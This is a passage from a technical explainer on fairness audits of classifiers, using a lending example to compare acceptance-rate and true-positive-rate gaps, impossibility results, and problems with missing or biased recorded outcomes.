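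Testing each pair of groups separately also produces false alarms. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so if all the true rates were equal, about two pairs would still fail a test at the 5% level. Tang and colleagues combine their test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an auditor flags. They prove that this limit holds in large samples for groups that do not overlap.

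Despite these difficulties, examining many groups can reveal gaps that audits by a single attribute miss. Suppose a bank accepts 60% of both younger women and older men but 40% of both older women and younger men, and the four groups are the same size. Its acceptance rate is 50% for women, men, younger people and older people, so an audit by sex or age alone would find no gap.

Groups soon become small when they are defined by more than one attribute. In the hiring example from *Group Fairness Metrics*, the classifier accepts 56% of the 107 men with the highest test score and 23% of the 22 non-binary applicants with that score. The gap is 33 percentage points, with an interval of roughly ± 20 points. Some auditors leave such groups out. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, drops groups with fewer than 25 people, and New York City's rules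 for audits of hiring software allow auditors to exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable rates, but Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Auditors can instead include the group and print its count beside the wide interval, which avoids overstating what the data show.

### Thresholds and average scores

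Both gaps depend on the threshold that turns scores into decisions. Suppose every applicant in group A has a score of 0.6, while half of group B has 0.9 and the other half 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts everyone in group A and half of group B, so the acceptance-rate gap (A minus B) is 0.50. At a threshold of 0.7, it accepts nobody in group A and half of group B, so the gap is −0.50. The average score is 0.6 in both groups, so comparing averages would show no gap.

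Average scores are convenient during training because they change smoothly as the model changes, whereas decisions change abruptly. Rivas and Frank limited the gap in average scores to about 7 percentage points in two kinds of model. On test data they had deliberately perturbed, the acceptance-rate gaps were 0.25 percentage points in one and 2.9 in the other. As Rivas and Frank note, limiting the gap in scores doesn't guarantee a limit on the gap in decisions. An audit of decisions should use the bank's actual threshold and include results at other thresholds if the bank may change it.

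### What an audit table should contain

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review of 42 studies, found shortcomings in how researchers quantify uncertainty and handle intersecting groups. A table for the running example could begin with the counts, so that readers can check every rate and see how many people it is based on.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap, A − B (95% interval) | Ratio, B/A (95% interval) |
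|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 560/1,000 = 0.56 | 280/1,000 = 0.28 | 0.28 (0.24 to 0.32) | 0.50 (0.45 to 0.56) |
| True-positive | 480/600 = 0.80 | 210/300 = 0.70 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.875 (0.80 to 0.95) |
| False-positive | 80/400 = 0.20 | 70/700 = 0.10 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) | 0.50 (0.37 to 0.67) |

The notes to the table should state the threshold, the definition of the recorded outcome, the dates and source of the sample, and the method used to calculate the intervals. Ceross and Zhu also ask for any tolerance and the reasons for it, and they require auditors to set the tolerance before seeing the results. They ask for the population weights too, because weighting can reverse a finding. In their census example, updating a model appeared to narrow the false-positive gap between Black and white people when every record counted equally, but to widen it when each record was weighted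 by the number of people it represented.

The same table should include rows for intersecting groups, and note any groups the auditor left out and the number of people whose group is unknown. If the audit compares several models, the auditor should also report how much the results change when the whole process is repeated. Tomar used each of a set of audits to recommend one of five training methods. Rerunning an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sampled records, changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons.

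## What unequal base rates do to the two gaps

The acceptance-rate gap in the running example is almost three times as large as the TPR gap, mostly because the base rate is 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Sampling error does not explain the difference. Simple algebra shows how much the base rates contribute, and which fairness criteria a classifier can satisfy together when base rates differ.

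### Splitting the acceptance-rate gap

Everyone the bank accepts is either qualified or unqualified. The bank accepts a fraction TPR of the qualified people, who are a share π of the group, and a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − π. Therefore

acceptance rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

For group A this gives 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56, and for group B it gives 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.28. The acceptance rate is an average of the TPR and FPR, weighted by the base rate. Any classifier that does better than chance has a higher TPR than FPR, so a group with a larger share of qualified people will have a higher acceptance rate even if the TPR and FPR are the same in every group.

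To see how much of the gap comes from the base rates, imagine that the bank treated group A's qualified and unqualified applicants as it now treats group B's. Group A's acceptance rate would be 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.46. The drop from 0.56 to 0.46 comes from differences in the TPR and the FPR. The remaining distance, from 0.46 to group B's 0.28, comes only from the base rates. Rivas and Frank add and subtract this intermediate rate to obtain an exact formula:

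acceptance-rate gap = π_A·(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − π_A)·(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (π_A − π_B)·(TPR_B − FPR_B).

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in TPR | 0.60 × 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Difference in FPR | 0.40 × 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Difference in base rates | 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.10) | 0.18 |
| Total | | 0.28 |

Base rates account for nearly two thirds of the total. The split depends a little on which group's rates are used as the standard. The formula applies group B's TPR and FPR to both groups, but an analyst could equally apply group A's, and the contributions would then be 0.03, 0.07 and 0.18. The base-rate term is the same under both standards only because the TPR gap and the FPR gap happen to be equal. If group A's FPR were 0.10 instead of 0.20, the base-rate term would be 0.18 with group B's rates and 0.21 with group A's, so anyone who reports such a split should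 state which standard it uses.

The three terms can have different signs and cancel, so the acceptance-rate gap may be small even when the groups' TPRs and FPRs differ greatly. The two gaps are sure to have the same sign if the groups have equal base rates and equal FPRs, because then only the first term remains and the acceptance-rate gap is the TPR gap multiplied by the base rate.

### Perfect classifiers and equalized odds

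A perfect classifier accepts every qualified applicant and nobody else, so its TPR is 1 in both groups and its TPR gap is zero. Each group's acceptance rate equals its base rate, so the acceptance-rate gap equals the difference in base rates, which is 0.30 here. If the bank stopped making mistakes, its TPR gap would fall from 0.10 to zero, but its acceptance-rate gap would rise from 0.28 to 0.30. It would still fail the 80% rule, because group B's acceptance rate would be half of group A's. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that statistical parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

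An imperfect classifier can also satisfy equalized odds. With equal TPRs and equal FPRs, the first two terms of the split vanish, which leaves

acceptance-rate gap = (π_A − π_B)·(TPR − FPR).

McNamara (2019) proved this formula in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* and used it to show that the acceptance-rate gap is in the same direction as the difference in base rates, but smaller, if the classifier is better than chance but makes some mistakes. This is because TPR − FPR then lies between 0 and 1. If the base rates differ by 0.30 and both groups have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20, the gap is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The gap grows as the classifier becomes more accurate, reaching 0.30 for a perfect classifier. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved the same upper limit for any classifier that satisfies equalized odds in *Conditional Learning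 of Fair Representations*.

Statistical parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, because the product in the formula is zero only when one of its factors is zero. If the TPR equals the FPR, an applicant who would repay is no more likely to get a loan than one who would default, as in a lottery. The bank now accepts 840 of its 2,000 applicants, or 42%. A lottery for the same number of loans would accept about 42% of the people in every cell of the table. It would satisfy both criteria but reduce the number of qualified applicants who get loans from 690 to about 378.

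Exact equality is a demanding standard, and a bank may be content to keep each gap within a tolerance. Suppose that the acceptance-rate gap, the TPR gap and the FPR gap must all be no larger than ε in either direction. Rearranging the split shows that

(π_A − π_B)·(TPR_B − FPR_B) ≤ 2ε.

With a tolerance of 0.05, group B's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most 0.10/0.30 = 0.33. The current difference is 0.60, so the bank would need a classifier that separates the two classes much less well. With a tolerance of 0.10, the limit is 0.67 and the current difference would be acceptable. The conflict is therefore more severe when the tolerance is small relative to the difference in base rates.

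McNamara's version for approximate equalized odds measures how far each group's rates differ from the overall rates in percentages. If the overall TPR is 0.80, the overall FPR is 0.20 and each group's rates are within 5% of these figures, the acceptance-rate gap must be between about 0.13 and 0.23. The gap can be zero only if some group's TPR or FPR differs from the overall rate by at least 19%.

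### A minimum number of errors

Statistical parity also limits how accurate a classifier can be. A group's error rate is the share of its members whom the bank wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. Every wrong acceptance raises the number of people accepted above the number qualified by one, and every wrong rejection lowers it by one. If q is the group's acceptance rate, then

q − π = (share wrongly accepted) − (share wrongly rejected).

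The error rate is the sum of these two shares, so it is at least as large as the difference between them, |q − π|.

Under statistical parity, q is the same in both groups. Adding the two error rates gives

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |q − π_A| + |q − π_B| ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

The last step follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from π_A to π_B is at most the distance from π_A to q plus the distance from q to π_B. Zhao, Coston and colleagues credit this bound to an earlier paper by Zhao and Gordon. They add that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates.

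In the running example, the error rates must sum to at least 0.30, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. A bank that knew exactly who would repay could reach this minimum by accepting 450 people from each group. In group A it would accept 450 of the 600 qualified applicants and wrongly reject 150. In group B it would accept all 300 qualified applicants and 150 unqualified ones.

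This bound means that under statistical parity, no amount of better data could bring the sum of the two groups' error rates below 0.30. The present classifier makes 200 mistakes in group A and 160 in group B, so its error rates sum to 0.36. A different classifier could, in principle, satisfy statistical parity and make fewer mistakes than this one, so the bound does not measure what the bank would lose by adopting parity.

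The bound also weakens if the bank tolerates some difference in acceptance rates. By the same argument, the error rates must then sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the acceptance-rate gap. With a gap of 0.10, the minimum is 0.20. The bound counts both kinds of mistake equally, even if one costs the lender more.

### Closing both gaps at once

The acceptance-rate gap and the TPR gap can both be zero even when base rates differ. Equal opportunity requires equal TPRs but puts no condition on unqualified applicants, so a bank can equalise TPRs and then accept enough unqualified people from group B to equalise acceptance rates. People who claim otherwise, as is common, are confusing equal opportunity with equalized odds, which also requires equal FPRs.

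If the bank keeps its present decisions for group A and raises group B's TPR to 0.80, it accepts 240 of group B's qualified applicants. To match the 560 people it accepts from group A, it must also accept 320 of group B's 700 unqualified applicants, for an FPR of 0.457.

| | Group A | Group B now | Group B with both gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 480 of 600 | 210 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
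| Unqualified people accepted | 80 of 400 | 70 of 700 | 320 of 700 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.457 |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 86% | 75% | 43% |

Both gaps are zero, but more than half of group B's borrowers would default. With the earlier utilities of 1 for a repaid loan, −3 for a default and 0 for a rejection, group B's average would fall from 0 to −0.72, while group A's would stay at 0.24. Both rate gaps can therefore fall to zero while the difference in average utility between the groups grows from 0.24 to 0.96.

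For any common TPR, setting the two acceptance rates equal and solving for group B's FPR gives

FPR_B = [TPR·(π_A − π_B) + (1 − π_A)·FPR_A] / (1 − π_B).

The result is smallest when the bank accepts no unqualified people from group A at all, so

FPR_B ≥ TPR·(π_A − π_B) / (1 − π_B).

With a TPR of 0.80, the minimum is 0.343, or 240 unqualified people in group B. The bank could halve this number by halving the TPR to 0.40, but it would then reject 60% of the qualified people in both groups.

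Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, prove that statistical parity and equal opportunity are compatible for a wide range of unequal base rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an invented example in which a bank selects mortgage applications for closer review. One third of the experienced workers would repay on time, compared with one tenth of the young workers. The bank can equalise any two of the selection, true-positive and false-positive rates across the groups and still prefer applicants who would repay, but if it equalises all three, its selection is no better than random.

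| Rates the bank equalises | Acceptance rate: experienced, young | TPR: experienced, young | FPR: experienced, young |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| TPR and FPR | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate and TPR | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.26 |
| Acceptance rate and FPR | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.30 |

A classifier can arithmetically close both gaps, but a lender is unlikely to arrive at one that does by accident. If the bank in the running example keeps everyone it now accepts, closing both gaps exactly requires accepting 280 more people from group B, of whom exactly 30 are qualified. Group B's 720 rejected applicants include 90 qualified people. If the bank drew 280 of the 720 at random, it would pick 35 qualified people on average, so it would have to choose slightly worse than at random to pick only 30.

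If the bank chose better than that, group B would have the higher TPR. With a random draw, group B's TPR would average about 0.82, against 0.80 in group A. If the bank used its scores to find the best of the 280, group B's lead would probably be much larger. Rivas and Frank state that the TPR gap reverses exactly when group B's TPR rises relative to group A's by more than the original gap. They also observed such reversals when they trained models on census data to have more equal acceptance rates.

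The same difficulty appears if the bank uses a separate threshold for each group. As it lowers a threshold, the TPR and FPR rise together along an ROC curve. If the scores distinguish qualified from unqualified people equally well in both groups, the groups share one curve, and an equal TPR normally means an equal FPR. The bank would then satisfy equalized odds, so it could equalize acceptance rates only by accepting people at random, accepting everyone or accepting no one. To close both gaps, a useful classifier must be worse at telling qualified from unqualified people in group B than in group A. This can happen because the bank has poorer data on group B or deliberately ignores some of what it knows.

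### When base rates are equal

Equal base rates remove the third term of the split, but one gap still does not determine the other. Rivas and Frank prove this with an example in which half of each group is qualified. In group A, the bank accepts a fraction t of the qualified applicants and no one else. In group B, it accepts a fraction t of the unqualified applicants and no one else. Both acceptance rates are t/2, so the acceptance-rate gap is zero, but the TPR gap is t. Since t can be anything from 0 to 1, and swapping the rules for the two groups reverses the sign of the TPR gap, a zero acceptance-rate gap is compatible with any TPR gap from −1 to 1.

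With 1,000 applicants in each group and t = 0.4, the bank makes 200 loans in each group. All of group A's borrowers will repay and all of group B's will default. An audit of acceptance rates would show no difference between the groups.

No ordinary lender behaves like this, but a milder version is quite plausible. If the bank's data are less informative about group B, its classifier might have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in group A, and a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40 in group B. With a base rate of one half in both groups, it accepts half of each group, but qualified people are twice as likely to be turned down in group B as in group A. The acceptance rates are equal because the extra wrong acceptances in group B offset the extra wrong rejections, though these errors affect different people.

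### Calibration and predictive parity

The best-known impossibility results, by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, concern other combinations of fairness criteria. Neither shows that closing the acceptance-rate gap conflicts with closing the TPR gap.

Chouldechova's result concerns predictive parity and equalized odds. Garg and colleagues prove it from the definition of PPV, the share of accepted people who are qualified. Rearranging that definition gives

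FPR = TPR · [π / (1 − π)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the PPV is 1, meaning the bank accepts no unqualified people, or the TPR is zero. A PPV of 1 makes the FPR zero in both groups but doesn't limit the TPR, so a bank that accepted half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else would have equal PPVs, TPRs and FPRs. Statements of the theorem that make an exception only for perfect prediction omit this case, though a lender that cannot be sure who will repay is unlikely to achieve it.

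Predictive parity and equal opportunity are compatible if no other criterion is imposed. If the bank accepted 240 qualified and 40 unqualified people from group B, the TPR would be 0.80 and the PPV 86% in both groups. Group B's FPR would be 40/700 = 0.057, against 0.20 in group A. The bank would accept 280 people from group B, as many as now, so the acceptance-rate gap would still be 0.28. To close that gap too while keeping the TPR at 0.80, group B's FPR would have to rise instead, to 0.457.

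Statistical parity and predictive parity are also compatible, but only if the bank accepts a much smaller share of qualified people in group A than in group B. Garg and colleagues show that the ratio of the TPRs must be the inverse of the ratio of the base rates. Group A's base rate is twice group B's, so its TPR must be half of group B's and cannot exceed 0.50. For example, if the bank accepted 240 qualified and 40 unqualified people from each group, the TPR would be 0.80 for group B and 0.40 for group A.

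Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied the scores behind decisions. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group who have a score of v, a share v is qualified.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

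They proved that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If x is the average score of unqualified people and y that of qualified people, then

(1 − π)·x + π·y = π.

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, this gives two equations in two unknowns:

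0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3.

Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With imperfect scores, at least one average must differ between the groups. For instance, if unqualified people average 0.15 in both groups, qualified people must average 0.90 in group A and 0.65 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

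They discuss statistical parity separately and define it for scores as an equal average score in each group. This conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because each group's calibrated scores average to its base rate. They say it also conflicts with the two balance conditions taken together, which is true unless qualified and unqualified people have the same average score, the equivalent of a lottery for scores.

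However, calibrated scores can lead to equal acceptance rates even when the groups' base rates, and therefore their average scores, differ. Garg and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 people and three possible scores. In both groups, each score equals the share of people with that score who are qualified. The first group has 40 people at 0.40, 20 at 0.50 and 40 at 0.75, for a base rate of 56%. The second has 40, 40 and 20 people at the same scores, for a base rate of 51%. With a threshold of 0.49, the decision-maker accepts 60 people from each group. With a threshold of 0.55, it accepts 40 from the first group and 20 from the second.

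### Which criteria can hold together

Defrance and De Bie systematically examined which combinations of seven fairness criteria a classifier can satisfy without relying on equal base rates. The criteria are statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive parity, equal false-positive rates, equal accuracy, an equal share of qualified people among those rejected, and an equal ratio of wrong rejections to wrong acceptances.

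Defrance and De Bie count a combination of criteria as possible only if it can hold across a range of base rates and lets each cell of the confusion matrix take a range of values. By this definition, all 21 pairs are possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. They call a possible set maximal if adding any other criterion would make it impossible. There are 12 maximal sets, seven pairs and five triples.

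Each triple imposes a condition on the classifier when base rates differ.

| Criteria that can hold together | Condition when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates, TPRs and FPRs | The TPR equals the FPR |
| Equal TPRs, FPRs and accuracy | The TPR equals one minus the FPR |
| Equal TPRs, predictive parity, equal ratio of wrong rejections to wrong acceptances | Any two of these normally imply the other |
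| Equal FPRs, equal share qualified among the rejected, equal ratio of wrong rejections to wrong acceptances | Any two of these normally imply the other |
| Predictive parity, equal share qualified among the rejected, equal accuracy | Decisions are wrong equally often among the accepted and the rejected |

Statistical parity appears in only one triple, and a classifier that satisfies that triple is a lottery, meaning its decisions carry no information about who is qualified. Some other works, including a textbook by Barocas and colleagues, call that triple incompatible because they require decisions to carry some of this information. The mathematics is the same in both accounts, and the only disagreement is over whether a lottery should count as a solution.

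Four of the seven maximal pairs combine statistical parity with one other criterion: predictive parity, equal accuracy, an equal share of qualified people among the rejected, or an equal ratio of wrong rejections to wrong acceptances. The other three combine equal opportunity with an equal share of qualified people among the rejected, equal FPRs with predictive parity, and equal accuracy with an equal ratio of wrong rejections to wrong acceptances.

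Two fairness criteria can be compatible and still limit accuracy. With base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, a classifier that satisfies statistical parity and is equally accurate in both groups can classify at most 85% of each group correctly. This agrees with the error bound, since two error rates of 0.15 sum to 0.30, the difference in base rates.

The definition also excludes some combinations that can hold in special cases. For example, equal acceptance rates, equal TPRs and equal accuracy are compatible if the TPR is exactly 0.50 in both groups. In the running example, the bank could accept 300 qualified and 80 unqualified people from group A, and 150 qualified and 230 unqualified people from group B. It would then accept 38% of each group and classify 62% of each group correctly. Defrance and De Bie exclude this case because the bank could not choose a different TPR.

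### Acceptance rates without recorded outcomes

Bargh and colleagues considered audits that lack reliable records of who was qualified. An auditor can still compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Auditors used this comparison to examine how a Dutch agency checked whether students were entitled to their grants. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also includes the comparison in its framework for assessing risk profiling, where being selected is unwelcome because it means closer investigation.

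Bargh and colleagues prove that every group's share of the people accepted matches its share of the applicants exactly when the selection rates are equal, so comparing the two shares tests for statistical parity. In the running example, group B makes up half of the applicants but only a third of the people accepted.

They then plot what such a test leaves open. For a group with a known base rate π and acceptance rate q, the possible pairs of TPR and FPR lie on a straight line:

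TPR = q/π − [(1 − π)/π]·FPR.

The slope depends on the base rate, so two groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes. If both groups have acceptance rate q, their lines cross only where the TPR and the FPR both equal q, as in the lottery. Unless both groups are at that point, they differ in TPR, FPR or both.

Comparing acceptance rates therefore does not show whether a classifier makes mistakes equally often among the qualified members of each group. Bargh and colleagues advise auditors to find out or estimate whether base rates differ before interpreting the comparison.

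An auditor could learn little about the TPR gap even from exact base rates. With a base rate of 0.60 and an acceptance rate of 0.56, group A's TPR can range from 0.27 to 0.93. With a base rate of 0.30 and an acceptance rate of 0.28, group B's can range from 0 to 0.93. The TPR gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.93. To narrow that range, the auditor needs to know which of the accepted and rejected people were qualified.

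## Checking the recorded outcomes behind the true-positive rate

The outcome data used to calculate a TPR can have three problems. Outcomes are usually missing for rejected people, some recorded outcomes are wrong, and in some settings the decision itself changes the outcome. Each can change the measured TPR gap or even reverse it. The acceptance-rate gap stays at 0.28 because it does not depend on outcomes.

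### Outcomes seen only for accepted people

A decision-maker that learns outcomes only for the people it accepts has what researchers call "selective labels". *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that if a lender in this position calculates the TPR gap from accepted applicants alone, the gap is always zero. Everyone in the calculation has a loan, so the TPR is 1 in both groups however the lender treats them.

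The bank can calculate how far the missing outcomes could move the result. In group B, 210 of the people it accepted repaid. If none of the 720 people it rejected would have repaid, the group's TPR is 1. If all of them would have, it is 210/930, or 0.23. Similarly, group A's TPR lies between 480/920, or 0.52, and 1. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.77. Unlike sampling error, this uncertainty does not shrink as the number of applicants grows.

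The usual way to narrow the range is to predict the missing outcomes from accepted applicants with similar records. This works if accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". It fails if a loan officer rejected applicants for reasons that were not recorded.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses this assumption to estimate the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that a lender could achieve. The method gives more weight to accepted people who had a low chance of acceptance, because they stand in for similar people who were turned down. It therefore requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance. A bank that rejects everyone below a strict cut-off does not meet this condition.

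Such a bank could accept a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it accepted 72 of the 720 it would normally reject in group B, about 9 would repay, which suggests that 90 of the 720 are qualified. The 95% interval runs from roughly 35 to 145, so group B's TPR would lie between 0.59 and 0.86, a much narrower range than 0.23 to 1. But about 63 of the 72 would default, which would lose the bank money and might leave those borrowers worse off too.

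Predictions also need to be more accurate than one might expect. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when a lender fills in missing outcomes with predictions,

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r·e/m),

where r is the group's rejection rate, e is the amount by which the model overstates the share of rejected people who are qualified, and m is the group's base rate after the lender fills in the outcomes. Suppose the model overstates that share by 5 percentage points in both groups. Group A's measured TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.77, but group B's falls from 0.70 to 0.625, and the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15. If the model understates the share by 5 points instead, the gap shrinks to about 0.04. The same error has a larger effect in group B because the bank rejects more of its members and fewer of them are qualified.

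### Assumptions that narrow the range

An auditor who doubts that outcomes are missing at random can allow for a limited difference between accepted and rejected people. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate the range of TPRs that is compatible with any such limit. They describe three ways to set one:

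- The auditor can assume that the outcome rate among rejected people lies between two chosen multiples of the rate among accepted people with the same features.
- A substitute outcome, such as default on a credit card, may be available for everyone. The auditor must then assume that it matches the true outcome as often among rejected people as among similar accepted people.
- Cases may go to strict or lenient decision-makers more or less at random. Lenient ones reveal outcomes for people whom strict ones would have rejected. The auditor must assume that the choice of decision-maker is unrelated to whether a person is qualified.

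The first approach is easy to try on the running example if we ignore features. Among accepted people, 86% are qualified in group A and 75% in group B. If rejected people are between one tenth and one half as likely to be qualified as accepted people in their group, group A's TPR lies between 0.72 and 0.93, and group B's between 0.44 and 0.80. The gap could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.49, so the auditor still can't tell which group has the higher TPR.

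Adding the assumption that the multiple is the same in both groups narrows the range of possible gaps to between 0.13 and 0.28. The true gap, 0.10, is outside that range because the assumption is false. The true multiple is about 0.32 in group A and 0.17 in group B. The bank could not have discovered this mistake from its own data.

It therefore helps to report how strong an assumption a finding needs. Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applications suggested that a credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how large those differences would have to be for the disparity to disappear (the "breakdown" level), so readers could judge whether differences that large were plausible.

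Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences between judges to study an algorithm that recommended which defendants to release before trial. Their data covered 595,186 cases in New York City and 268 judges, assigned effectively at random within each court and period. If a judge had released every defendant, the outcomes for all of that judge's defendants would have been observed. No judge did, so the researchers plotted outcomes against judges' release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

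They estimated that the algorithm would release white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. Using only the defendants whom judges had released would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points. Selective labels therefore mattered little here, but New York's judges released 73% of defendants, while the bank accepts only 28% of group B.

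Most of the disparity was among defendants who would have committed misconduct. The estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. The gap among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, which is the TPR gap, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), the same three economists used judge assignment to build new algorithms that removed the measured discrimination. These were also more accurate, because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

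### Outcomes recorded wrongly for one group

Suppose the bank has an outcome on file for every applicant, perhaps taken from their other debts, but some of these outcomes are wrong. If the file lists 60 of group B's 90 rejected qualified applicants as unqualified, only 240 people in group B appear to be qualified. The bank accepted 210 of them, so group B's measured TPR rises to 0.875. The gap changes from 0.10 to −0.075, and the bank appears to favour group B.

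The effect depends on which records are wrong.

| Group B's records | Recorded as qualified | Of these, accepted | Measured TPR | TPR gap | Acceptance-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 60 rejected qualified people listed as unqualified | 240 | 210 | 0.875 | −0.075 | 0.28 |
| 60 qualified people, chosen at random, listed as unqualified | 240 | 168 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
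| 70 unqualified people, chosen at random, listed as qualified | 370 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

If the file misses qualified people at random, it misses accepted and rejected ones in proportion, so the TPR stays the same on average. Randomly recording unqualified people as qualified does distort the TPR. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that the measured TPR is then an average of the true TPR and the FPR, weighted by the shares of truly qualified and truly unqualified people among those recorded as qualified. In the last row of the table, 300 of the 370 people recorded as qualified truly are, so the measured TPR is (300/370) × 0.70 + (70/370) × 0.10 = 0.59.

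The best-known case of a biased recorded outcome comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for their need for care. But because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. In a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their costs were only 12% higher.

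The researchers tested the proxy by comparing it with a more direct measure of health. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers did not calculate a TPR gap, but if "qualified" meant having high costs, the TPR would leave out sick patients whose costs were low because they had received too little care.

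The fix was to change what the algorithm predicted. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure.

Often no better measure of the outcome is available. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, ask how many records would have to be wrong to overturn a finding. If a share α of a group is qualified but recorded as unqualified, the group's TPR is lowest if the decision-maker rejected all of these people and highest if it accepted them all.

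In the running example, an auditor with the faulty file sees 210 accepted and 30 rejected qualified people in group B. If the auditor suspects that another 60 are hidden, the true TPR lies between 210/300 = 0.70 and 270/300 = 0.90, and the gap between −0.10 and 0.10. Just 23 hidden people would make the gap positive again if all were rejected. An auditor who cannot rule out errors in 2.3% of group B's records should not claim that the bank favours group B.

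Fogliato and colleagues applied this approach to COMPAS, the score that predicts reoffending. COMPAS data record arrests, and police arrest people of some races more often than others for the same offences. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

Suppose that Black defendants' records are accurate, but that another 12% of white defendants reoffended without being caught, which would make the true reoffending rates equal. If a low-risk label counts as acceptance, white defendants' measured TPR is 0.77, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.96. If more than 23% of the uncaught reoffenders received high-risk labels, the true value is above 0.77 and the gap with Black defendants is larger than the measured one. That seems likely,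 since 52% of the white defendants known to have reoffended received high-risk labels. This analysis suggests that the disparity in error rates could remain, or even grow, if the true reoffending rates were equal, which counters some people's argument that it was merely a result of unequal reoffending rates.

### Decisions that change the outcome

A recorded outcome can be accurate and still mislead if the decision helped to cause it. Blandin and Kash take an example from Imai and Jiang in which a judge either detains or releases people convicted of a crime. Release counts as acceptance, and a person is ordinarily "qualified" if they do not reoffend. But prison may cause some people to reoffend and prevent others from doing so, so there are four types of people.

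| Type | If detained | If released | Qualified by recorded outcome | Qualified by counterfactual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | does not reoffend | does not reoffend | always | yes |
| Backlash | reoffends | does not reoffend | only if released | yes |
| Preventable | does not reoffend | reoffends | only if detained | no |
| Dangerous | reoffends | reoffends | never | no |

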